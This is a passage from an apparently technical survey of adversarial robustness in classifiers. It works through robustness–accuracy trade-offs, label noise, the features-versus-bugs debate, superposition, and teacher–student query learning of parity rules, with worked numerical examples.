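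Suppose loan applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the teacher's rule is to approve everyone who scores 5 or more. The officers who record the labels follow this rule except between 5 and 6, where they reject 80% of applicants. The Bayes-optimal rule for the recorded labels therefore approves only scores of 6 or more. An attack can change a score by at most 0.5.

| Student | Error on the records | $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ | Disagreement with the teacher | Objective |
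|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves from 6 | 2% | 5% | 10% | $0.02+0.05\lambda$ |
| Approves from 5 | 8% | 0% | 0% | $0.08$ |

The 5% in the first row are applicants with scores between 6 and 6.5. The student rightly approves them, but a small reduction in their scores makes it reject them when the teacher would still approve. The two objectives are equal at $\lambda=1.2$, so the best student fits the records below this weight and follows the teacher above it. This change lowers accuracy on the recorded labels from 98% to 92%, which makes robustness seem to reduce accuracy, but accuracy measured against the teacher rises from 90% to 100%.

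Minimisers aren't always close to the base classifier when $\lambda$ is large, although Suggala and colleagues expect them to be. Suppose no applicants score between 6 and 6.6. The student that approves from 6 is wrong about everyone between 5 and 6, yet its $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is zero, because $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ subtracts mistakes that existed before the attack and no correctly approved applicant is close enough for an attack to move them into the mistaken region. This student therefore has the lowest objective at every $\lambda$. Using the error-region risk as the second term would avoid the problem, because it counts the existing mistakes.

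The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues contains the same conflict if the teacher labels inputs by the first feature alone. The classifier that matches 99.9% of the recorded labels then agrees with the teacher only about 95% of the time, while the robust classifier always agrees. Tsipras and colleagues also note that people do worse than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

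### The size of the trade-off under the usual definition

When robustness is judged by the original input's label, it can still conflict with accuracy even if the learner knows the whole distribution. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an extreme case in which the inputs are spread over an interval and the label alternates between stripes as wide as the attack budget. The Bayes rule makes no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within reach of the other label. A constant classifier has an ordinary error and a robust error of 50%, so it does better under the norm-bounded loss. Relative to a teacher who intends the stripes, the Bayes rule makes no errors, even on perturbed inputs.

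A decomposition published in November 2026 explains where such costs come from. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, take the lowest possible ordinary error as the baseline. Let $\mathcal{E}_0(S)$ be the student's ordinary error above this baseline, $\mathcal{E}_r(S)$ its norm-bounded 0–1 loss above the same baseline, and $B_r(S)$ its prediction-change risk, the probability that a random input lies within $r$ of a change of answer. For two classes,

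$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}_0(S)+B_r(S)\big)\le \mathcal{E}_r(S)\le \mathcal{E}_0(S)+B_r(S).$$

If the student gives the same answer everywhere within reach of an input, the attack does not increase the loss there. If both answers occur within reach, the attacker can always cause a mistake, so the loss is 1, while the baseline at that input is at most one half. In the two-squares example with $r=1.2$, the Bayes rule that switches in the middle has $\mathcal{E}_0=0$, $B_r=0.1$ and $\mathcal{E}_r=0.07$.

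$B_r$ penalizes the student at every boundary, even where the teacher's label changes too, so the student can do better by ignoring small regions. Suppose the label probability crosses one half on an interval of width $h$ and differs from one half there by about $h$. Ignoring the interval raises ordinary error by about $h^2$, while keeping it puts roughly a share $r$ of the inputs within reach of a boundary. The added error is therefore smaller than the penalty when the interval is narrower than about $\sqrt r$. If the teacher intended the different label there, the more robust student is wrong on that interval.

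The resulting conflict can be mild. In one of Zhang, Peng and Yang's examples, with $n$ training points and a budget of $n^{-1/2}$, requiring the best rate for ordinary error multiplies the excess adversarial error by about $n^{1/24}$. Ignoring constants, this is a factor of 1.8 for a million training points, and both kinds of excess error still go to zero as $n$ grows.

Unequal class sizes also produce a trade-off. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that for two normally distributed classes of equal size, the Bayes rule is also the most robust classifier, but the two differ when one class is more common. For example, suppose the classes have means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 1, and 80% of inputs belong to the first. The Bayes rule switches between classes at −0.69 and has an ordinary error of 11.2%. With a budget of 0.5, the most robust classifier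 switches at −1.39, which lowers the robust error from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the ordinary error to 13.7%.

For other normally distributed classes, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training loses a constant amount of ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. But the distribution doesn't always determine the size of the loss. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several classifiers are optimally robust but differ in ordinary error, so choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error reduces the loss.

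### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images with different labels. The distance was 0.737 for MNIST, where the usual attack budget is 0.1, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 0.031. For a restricted version of ImageNet, after leaving out a few duplicated or very noisy images, the distance was 0.180 and the budget 0.005. If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is accurate and withstands every attack smaller than $r$, because an input less than $r$ from its own class is more than $r$ from every other class.

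These measurements are evidence against the view that overlapping classes cause the loss of accuracy on the benchmarks. They cover only the images in the datasets, so they do not rule out rare photographs from different classes that lie closer together. They also do not establish the margin condition for a human teacher, since people give some CIFAR-10 images a different label, or no label, after changes within the usual perturbation budget.

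### Limited models and finite data

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but lie outside the class of models in use. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, discuss a problem by Nakkiran in which no linear classifier can have both low ordinary error and low robust error. Nakkiran attributed this to the simplicity of the models, and Morris and colleagues prove a complementary result for unrestricted classifiers. Under the usual definition, and within any bounded region, the optimal robust classifier's decision region differs from the Bayes rule's by a distance of order $r$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt r$ if it has corners.

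The square root comes from rounding corners. In two dimensions, cutting a corner back by $h$ shortens the boundary by about $h$, which reduces adversarial risk by about $rh$. The cut also changes the label on an area of about $h^2$, where the classes differ in density by about $h$, so it adds about $h^3$ to the ordinary error. The two effects balance when $h$ is about $\sqrt r$. The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere and that the Bayes rule is unique, and neither is true of photographs. The finite-data version needs up to about $r^{-3d}$ examples in $d$ dimensions, which is infeasible for images.

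With fewer examples, robust training can fail to generalise. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, the adversarially trained network labelled 93.5% of training images correctly under attack, so it was flexible enough to fit them robustly, but it labelled only 43.5% of test images correctly under attack. They also added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES, a method by Zhang, Xing and colleagues that penalises a network when a small change to the input changes its answer. Robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

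Adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's error when data are scarce. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove this for linear regression problems in which one predictor has no ordinary or robust error. For example, suppose the true rule is $y=x_1$, where $x_1$ is 1 or −1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. An irrelevant feature $x_2$ is 1 or −1 on 10% of inputs and zero on the rest, and the signs are random and independent. If neither feature occurs in a small training set, the fit with the smallest weights sets both to zero, and its mean squared error is 0.01. Now add the input $(1,1)$ with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit it are one half each, and the error rises to 0.0275.

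Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled inputs, avoids this loss of accuracy in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it lowered both ordinary and robust error. In an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. If a shortage of data alone caused the loss, we would expect the opposite trend, unless even the full datasets are too small for robust learning.

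### Label noise

Wrong labels in the training set can cause mistakes relative to the teacher. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) studies students that fit every recorded label exactly. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random and 50 training examples of an input's class lie within the attacker's reach. The chance that at least one has a wrong label is 92%. The student repeats that label, so the attacker can cause a mistake by moving the input to that example.

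Their theorem turns this into a bound for any distribution on a bounded region. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover the possible inputs, and $q$ the share of wrong labels. If the number of training examples is at least

$$\frac{8N}{q}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1-\delta$ an attack succeeds on at least a quarter of inputs. For a unit square with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, 5% noise and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 158,000 examples. For MNIST it is a number with hundreds of digits, although experiments find a strong effect with ordinary training sets. Paleka and Sanyal prove that no much better bound holds for all distributions and classifiers, so the explanation must involve the kinds of function that networks tend to learn.

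Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors reduce robustness less than random errors at the same rate. They trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which three annotators decided each label and about 9% of the labels were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. The mislabelled images tended to be unusual, so they probably have few other images nearby. Label noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail under attack, especially as Guo found few wrong labels in the original test set.

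## Why training data leave the teacher's rule undetermined

A student can depart from its teacher even with perfect labels and unlimited data, because many rules give the right answer on every input that $\mu$ produces but differ from one another elsewhere. Training selects one of these rules, and nothing in the data ensures that it is the teacher's. Theorists have shown how this leads to adversarial examples in linear classifiers and small neural networks. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how far it also explains the failures of real image classifiers.

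### One unnecessary feature

Wang and colleagues split the student in the same way as the oracle, into a step that extracts features $G(x)$ and a simple decision rule. As before, $F(x)$ denotes the teacher's features and $d_T$ the distance between them, while $d_S$ denotes the distance between the student's features. They call a student "always robust" if it almost never gives different answers to two inputs that the teacher labels alike and considers close. This is weaker than strong adversarial robustness because the answers need not be right, so a student that always answers A meets the definition.

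Their main theorem compares the two distances. The student is always robust if

$$d_T\big(F(x),F(x')\big)<r\quad\text{implies}\quad d_S\big(G(x),G(x')\big)<s,$$

so that any two inputs close together for the teacher are also close together for the student. The proof assumes that the student gives the same answer to inputs less than $s$ apart in its own feature space, and the conclusion then follows at once. Wang and colleagues state that the condition is also necessary, but this needs a further assumption, since the student that always answers A is robust whatever features it extracts. When the condition fails, the student's decision may depend on something the teacher ignores, but it doesn't have to.

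One extra feature is enough to break the condition. Suppose the teacher labels inputs by the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2=x_1$ throughout the data. A student that uses the sign of $x_1+0.1x_2$ makes no mistakes on these data, or on any further data with $x_2=x_1$. The inputs $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-6)$ are at distance zero for the teacher, because they have the same $x_1$. But the student's scores for them are 0.55 and −0.1, so it labels them differently.

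Wang and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Features the student uses | Always robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the teacher's, plus others | No | No |
| All of the teacher's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Exactly the teacher's | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the teacher's | Yes | No |

They criticise developers of security software for assuming that more features always help. They also conclude that the choice of norm does not matter if the student and teacher use the same features. That holds only for sufficiently small changes, because two norms can differ by a large factor. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a change can be 388 times as large in the $\ell_2$ norm as in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

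The two-feature example works only because $x_2$ can fall to −6. If both features had to stay between −1 and 1, much as pixel values have to stay within a range, $x_2$ could change the score by at most 0.2, which is too little to flip the answer at $(0.5,0.5)$. A single small weight on a bounded feature does little harm, but an image classifier has thousands of inputs, and their small effects can add up.

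### Many tiny weights

Suggala and colleagues show how such weights add up. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\,w^*$ and variance 1 in each of $d$ features. Only $k$ entries of $w^*$ are nonzero, so the other $d-k$ features are noise. The teacher outputs the sign of $w^*\!\cdot x$, which is the Bayes rule. The student has the same $k$ weights as the teacher, plus a weight of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d-k}$ on each noise feature.

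According to their Theorem 6, if $w^*$ is long enough, the student's error is within 0.02 of the best possible. Yet its adversarial risk is at least 0.95 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of

$$r=\frac{2\|w^*\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d-k}}.$$

For example, a classifier might give nine relevant features a weight of 1 each and 10,000 noise features weights of 0.01 or −0.01. When the label is 1, the relevant features contribute 9 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The noise features contribute 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, because most of their effects cancel. Including the noise features raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.22%, which is about 22 mistakes instead of 13 or 14 in a test of 10,000 inputs.

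The attacker removes the cancellation by moving every noise feature by 0.18 in the direction that lowers the student's score. Each move lowers the score by only 0.0018, but together they lower it by

$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.18=18,$$

which takes the average from 9 to −9. The student now gives the wrong answer on more than 99% of inputs, while the teacher's label stays the same because the teacher ignores these features. With a million noise features and weights of 0.001, a step of 0.018 would be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of the altered panda uses the same sum.

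A student can also be fragile because it lacks some of the teacher's features, as Theorem 5 shows. Suppose the teacher gives 10,000 features equal weight and the student uses only the first 5,000. The student's error is 15.9% and the teacher's is 7.9%. An attacker who lowers the student's 5,000 features by 0.04 and raises the others by 0.04 leaves the teacher's score unchanged but can make the student contradict the teacher on more than 95% of inputs. That figure includes the 13% on which they already disagreed, which the paper's definition of adversarial risk would subtract. Wang and colleagues' table lists such a student as always robust, but their guarantee again covers only sufficiently small changes, and the change needed to defeat this student shrinks as the number of features grows.

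In both theorems the Bayes rule is unique, so the data do determine the right weights. But either a wrong rule is almost as accurate, or the student cannot represent the right one.

### Features that never vary

In Theorem 7 the cost is nothing at all. The irrelevant features are always exactly zero in the data, like the second coordinate in the example based on Petersen and Zech, so the inputs lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace and any weights on the irrelevant features give a Bayes rule. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and changes each one in proportion to the derivative of the loss. If the loss on an input is $\phi(y\,w\cdot x)$, then

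$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\phi(y\,w\cdot x)=\phi'(y\,w\cdot x)\,y\,x_i.$$

This is zero whenever $x_i=0$, so the weights on the unused features keep their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained student has zero ordinary error and an adversarial risk of at least 0.95. (Two normal distributions always overlap slightly, so "zero" should mean no error beyond the minimum possible.) If the unused weights start at about 0.01 and the student learns weights of 1 for the nine relevant features, the attack with steps of 0.18 works as before, even though the student now does exactly as well as the teacher on ordinary inputs.

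Adversarial training can remove these weights. For a linear student with the logistic loss, Suggala and colleagues show that the adversarial objective under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is at most the ordinary loss plus $\lambda r\sum_i|w_i|$. In the example, the unused weights contribute 100 of the 109 in this sum, so penalising the sum favours students without them. However, preferring small weights assumes something about the teacher. If $x_2=0$ throughout the data, a teacher who answers with the sign of $x_1-x_2$ produces the same training set as one who uses $x_1$ alone, and for the first teacher the penalty would lead to the wrong rule.

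*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. Training them on data in a linear subspace leaves a large gradient perpendicular to the subspace. The lower bound on the gradient's size grows with the share of directions in which the data do not vary and the share of active neurons. A large gradient guarantees an adversarial example if the network is smooth enough. Otherwise, the function might flatten out a short distance away.

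### A neural network as the teacher

Yang and colleagues (2021) use a fixed network as the teacher and ask what the student learns about the teacher's individual neurons. In their theory, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An earlier theorem by Yuandong Tian, one of the researchers, shows that if the data vary in every direction, then after ideal training each teacher neuron that influences the student has a counterpart in the student with the same weights, up to a positive factor.

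If the data lie in a subspace, the match between student and teacher holds only within it. Each neuron's weights have a part within the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Yang and colleagues prove that some student neuron matches the teacher neuron in the part within the subspace. The student neuron's perpendicular part depends on its random starting weights and can be arbitrarily large, since it has no effect on any training output. The training data don't determine the teacher either, because adding any perpendicular vector to its weights gives a different teacher that labels every training input the same way.

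The theorem assumes infinitely many data points and a training gradient of exactly zero at each one. A second theorem allows a small gradient and data that are only nearly flat. It bounds the angle between the student's and the teacher's weights in any chosen set of directions, but the bound loosens as the data vary less in those directions.

Yang and colleagues use a network as the teacher, so they can compute the correct label of any altered image and define attacks in both the error-region and the corrupted-instance sense. They call inputs of the first kind oracle-adversarial and inputs of the second kind data-adversarial.

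An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the theory with a small convolutional teacher and a student about 10% wider. One student learned from ordinary images and the other from oracle-adversarial images, both for 300 passes through the data. Under a strong $\ell_\infty$ attack, the adversarially trained student agreed with the teacher on 88.2% of images and the ordinary one on 74.4%. Under the corresponding $\ell_2$ attack, the figures were 96.3% and 94.0%. The adversarially trained student's neurons also matched the teacher's more closely, both inside and outside the data subspace. Adding random noise to the images during ordinary training improved the match too, as expected if the noise supplies the directions missing from the data.

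The accuracies may be too high. Images that the researchers computed on a separate network reduced agreement to 47.0% and 43.5%, although such attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. The direct attacks were probably weaker here because they maximised the difference in scores, which doesn't always change the label.

Another result complicates the explanation based on unused directions. For each image, Yang and colleagues ran the attack from two starting points. They called the result nearer to the data subspace in-plane and the other out-plane. The in-plane attack was slightly more harmful to every student they compared, by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, although the out-plane attack should have done more harm if unused directions were the main weakness. Training on in-plane attacks also gave better robustness, 88.9% to 89.3% compared with 83.1% to 83.6% for out-plane training.

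The test is weak, however, because neither attack was confined to the subspace or kept out of it. The researchers also defined the subspace generously, counting 17 of the 27 dimensions of the first layer's input patches (3 by 3 pixels in three colours) as belonging to the data. Still, the result does not support the idea that the harm comes mainly from directions absent from the data.

More training data alone do not seem to close the gap. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of images and captions to score how well a picture matches a text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". Starting from noise, the researchers easily produced images that scored at least 0.6 but still looked like noise. These images varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The set of high-scoring images for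 a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

### Predictive features that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the main cause inside the data. For them a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed alteration:

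$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust ones without changing what a person sees.

To test this, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to the next class in a fixed order. They labelled the altered image with that class, so to a person every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers chose the target classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%.

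These numbers are hard to explain by unused directions alone. Suppose again that all the data have the form $(t,0)$, the teacher uses the sign of $x_1$, and the attacked student is fragile only because of a leftover weight on $x_2$. The attack changes $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ almost unchanged. A new student trained on the altered inputs can learn that $x_2$ predicts the new label, or that $x_1$ predicts the opposite of the true label. On ordinary test inputs $x_2$ is zero, so the student can use only the reversed rule for $x_1$, which is always wrong. Since the real network did far better than chance, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered images and predict their class.

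Yang and colleagues offer a different reading, in which the attacked network is the teacher. The altered images carry the labels that this network gives them, so under this reading every label is correct, and it is no surprise that a student learns the network's rule. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer a similar suggestion by Eric Wallace. They agree that the student copies the attacked network's features, but argue that this would help on ordinary images only if the features in the perturbations were useful there. Yang and colleagues' reading also replaces people with the network as the teacher, and the labels are still wrong relative to people.

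### Replies and later tests

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that a small perturbation can contain faint traces of robust features. He attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target experiment to these traces. The fixed-order experiment controls for this, because each image's robust features still indicate its original class, which is no longer its label.

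Nakkiran (2019) raised a more fundamental objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He pointed out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. If $x_2$ is always zero, $x_1$ and $x_1+9x_2$ are equally useful by the formula, but a much smaller change to the input can reverse the second. The definition therefore counts the leftover weight on $x_2$ as part of a useful feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their formulas allow this and rely on the retraining experiment to rule it out.

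Nakkiran also constructed attacks for which that experiment fails. He searched for alterations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not an ensemble of ten others trained in the same way. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the altered images fooled a freshly trained network in the intended way, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. A network trained on these images with the shifted labels classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, which is below chance, as expected from the two-feature example. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

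In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often an ordinary attack exploits leftover random weights and how often it exploits predictive patterns. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random start, then measured how much the altered image changed the four networks' average output. Leftover random weights should differ from network to network, while predictive patterns should affect them all. An example therefore looks like a bug if it changed the average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference in output between images of the two classes.

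| Budget | Share of successful attacks that look like bugs, standard network |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

So most adversarial examples from the weakest attacks are bugs, but very few are at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. These shares cover only the examples the attack found, and it could have found others. Nakkiran's attack shows that at 8/255 nearly every image can be altered to fool one network but not the others. A defence that only stopped attacks on useful non-robust features would therefore leave most images open to attack.

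Crawford and colleagues also found that the two weaknesses respond differently to small random rotations, crops and colour changes. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images still received the attacker's label, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label. A training method that makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the network's weights reduced the number of bugs, but attackers did not need larger alterations to reverse the predictive features.

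### Whether the two explanations conflict

Suppose the teacher labelled every training image correctly and without randomness. The teacher's own rule then fits the data perfectly, so a student can fit them without any feature that the teacher ignores. A student that uses such a feature has found another rule that fits. In that case a useful non-robust feature is an example of underdetermination, not an alternative to it. The explanations differ in why the data don't determine the rule. A leftover weight acts on something that doesn't vary in the data, while a predictive feature varies together with the features the teacher uses, as the second coordinate does in the corner-squares example. Work on shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation studies the same ambiguity.

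Wang and colleagues made a large part of this argument in 2016. The extra feature in their illustration correlates with the one the teacher uses, and they suggested that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn similar unnecessary features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training yields a fragile one, while adversarial training yields a robust one.

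A student that gives up brittle features loses accuracy on the recorded labels if those features carry information about the labels that the teacher's features lack. This happens in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where the Bayes rule uses the brittle features. If the brittle features add no such information, any leftover weight on them can be removed without losing accuracy. The retraining experiment shows that networks can learn from brittle features, but not that those features add anything to what people already see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some may not, because they respond to small patterns entangled with ones that people recognise.

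*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) is a newer proposal that combines elements of both explanations. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If feature $i$ rises by $\delta_i$ and overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, the target rises by $\sum_i\delta_i\epsilon_i$, so small contributions add up just as they do with tiny weights. Each feature may be useful on ordinary images, even though the data almost never contain the combination.

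Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased their overlap and, with one exception, the models' vulnerability to attack. Adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, they could vary only robustness, and they measured superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct the first one's activity from a few features. Robust versions were easier to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. These results are consistent with superposition causing vulnerability but do not establish how much it contributes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training has this effect because each feature an attacker can flip adds to the training loss, and non-robust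 features also interfere more with others, so the model does better without them.

If predictive features cause most adversarial vulnerability, removing them from the training set might reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each image to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network trained on rebuilt images correctly classified 42.2% of attacked images at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255, however, the network trained on rebuilt images had an accuracy of 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

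*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a gap of this kind as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for a robust model. Crawford and colleagues instead conclude that the network had mostly gone back to non-robust features, even though the dataset had been built to exclude them, since fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 looked like bugs. A robust feature can be composed of many small non-robust ones, which a student trained in the ordinary way can learn separately. Even a dataset built to express one network's rule did not make another network learn it.

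## What a student can learn by querying the teacher

When many rules fit the training data, the student can ask the teacher about inputs missing from the data. How much this helps depends on the kind of question, what the student already knows about the form of the rule, and whether the teacher can answer.

### Three kinds of question

In a membership query, the student picks any input $x$ and the teacher returns its label $T(x)$. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) opens with an example from 1943, when Robert Dorfman looked for a cheap way to test men called up for the US army for syphilis. A laboratory can mix blood from many men and test the mixture, which is positive if at least one of them is infected. Each mixture is an input, the test result is its label, and the rule to be learned is the list of infected men. The number of tests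 needed depends on what the student knows about the rule in advance. If exactly one of 1,024 men is infected, ten tests find him, because each test can halve the number of candidates. If any number of men might be infected, there are $2^{1024}$ possible lists, and no scheme can guarantee to find the right one with fewer than 1,024 tests.

In an equivalence query, the student submits a whole rule. The teacher either confirms that the rule is right or returns a counterexample, an input on which the rule is wrong.

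In a statistical query, the student names a property of labelled inputs, such as "the third bit is 1 and the label is 1", and the teacher returns the fraction of inputs with that property under some distribution, accurate to within a small tolerance $\alpha$.

### A rule that averages do not reveal

Ma and Ying use statistical queries to argue that a student who asks questions may still fail to become robust. In their example, inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and the teacher's rule is a parity. The teacher has a set $K$ of positions, which always includes position 1, and counts the ones at those positions:

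$$T(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sum_{i\in K}x_i \text{ is even},\\ 0 & \text{if it is odd}.\end{cases}$$

The data generator $\mu$ produces only two strings, $00\ldots0$ and $10\ldots0$, with equal probability. Their labels are 1 and 0 whatever else $K$ contains, so the training data are the same for all $2^{d-1}$ possible teachers. The attack produces a single distribution $\nu$, uniform over all $2^d$ strings. To be robust to this attack with tolerance $\varepsilon$, the student must agree with the teacher on more than a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all strings.

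The student may choose any feature $h$, which assigns 0 or 1 to each string, and ask for the average of $h(x)T(x)$ under $\nu$. Ma and Ying interpret this as asking the teacher how much it uses the feature. According to their Theorem 2, if $\alpha$ is at least one over a polynomial, no student can become robust for every such teacher using a number of these queries that is polynomial in $d$.

The difficulty already appears with four bits. Suppose $K=\{1,3\}$ and the student asks about the feature $h(x)=x_3$. The product $h(x)T(x)$ is 1 only when the first and third bits are both 1, so its average is 1/4. The average is also 1/4 for the other seven possible teachers, including those that ignore the third bit. If the student instead asks about the parity of positions 1 and 3 together, the average is 1/2 for this teacher and 1/4 for the rest. But to ask that question, the student must already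 have picked the right set, and with 100 bits there are $2^{99}$ sets to try.

Cleverer features don't help much. Write $\chi_K(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in K}x_i}$, so that $T=(1+\chi_K)/2$. The answer to a query is then

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,T]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[h\,\chi_K].$$

Only the last term depends on the teacher. Different parities are uncorrelated under $\nu$, so the squares of $\mathbb{E}[h\,\chi_K]$ sum to at most 1 over all sets $K$. The last term therefore exceeds $\alpha$ in absolute value for at most $1/(4\alpha^2)$ teachers. For all the others, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[h]$ is an acceptable answer, and it doesn't depend on $K$. With $\alpha=0.01$, one query rules out at most 2,500 of the $2^{99}\approx 6\times10^{29}$ teachers. The student also can't choose a compromise between the remaining teachers, because no student agrees with more than one parity on over 90% of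 strings.

Ma and Ying state the theorem for any fixed $\varepsilon$, which is too strong. A student that always answers 1 agrees with every parity on exactly half the strings, so it passes without any queries when $\varepsilon$ is above one half. Their proof uses only strings that begin with 0, where the student's error rate can be twice its overall rate, so it needs $\varepsilon$ below one quarter. The counting argument above works for any fixed $\varepsilon$ below one half.

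### Five labels

In Theorem 3, the student can ask a different kind of question, requesting the labels of individual strings. If it knows that the rule is a parity, $d+1$ queries are enough. The student asks about the all-zeros string and each string with a single 1. If the label of a single-1 string differs from that of the all-zeros string, the position of its 1 belongs to $K$. For $d=4$ and $K=\{1,3\}$, the queries are as follows.

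| String | Teacher's label | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | The label for comparison |
| 1000 | 0 | Position 1 counts |
| 0100 | 1 | Position 2 does not count |
| 0010 | 0 | Position 3 counts |
| 0001 | 1 | Position 4 does not count |

The student can now label all 16 strings. For example, 1110 has ones at positions 1 and 3, an even number, so its label is 1. The training data already contained the first two rows, so the student needed only three new labels, or $d-1$ in general. Since this teacher is never uncertain, the student has strong robustness.

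### Whether the example calls for an active teacher

Ma and Ying conclude that robustness is better achieved, and perhaps only achievable, with an active teacher, one that volunteers information about how it classifies. In their reading, the student in Theorem 3 succeeds because the teacher has told it that the rule is a parity.

But Theorem 2 holds even if the student knows that the rule is a parity. Its counting argument covers every algorithm that works for all parities, including those designed only for parities, so telling the student the form of the rule would not reduce the number of statistical queries it needs. The results differ because the other theorem lets the student ask for individual labels.

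The student doesn't even have to choose the strings. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, points out that one can learn a parity from random labelled examples by solving linear equations. Let $k_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to $K$ and 0 otherwise. Each labelled string gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2:

$$k_1x_1+k_2x_2+\dots+k_dx_d = 1-T(x).$$

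Suppose the attack distribution produces 1011, 0110 and 0111, which the teacher labels 1, 0 and 0. Since $k_1=1$, the equations are $k_3+k_4=1$, $k_2+k_3=1$ and $k_2+k_3+k_4=1$. The last two give $k_4=0$, and then $k_3=1$ and $k_2=0$. For $d=100$, 109 random strings determine $K$ with probability above 99.9%. A passive student with a passive teacher would therefore succeed if the training strings came from $\nu$ instead of $\mu$.

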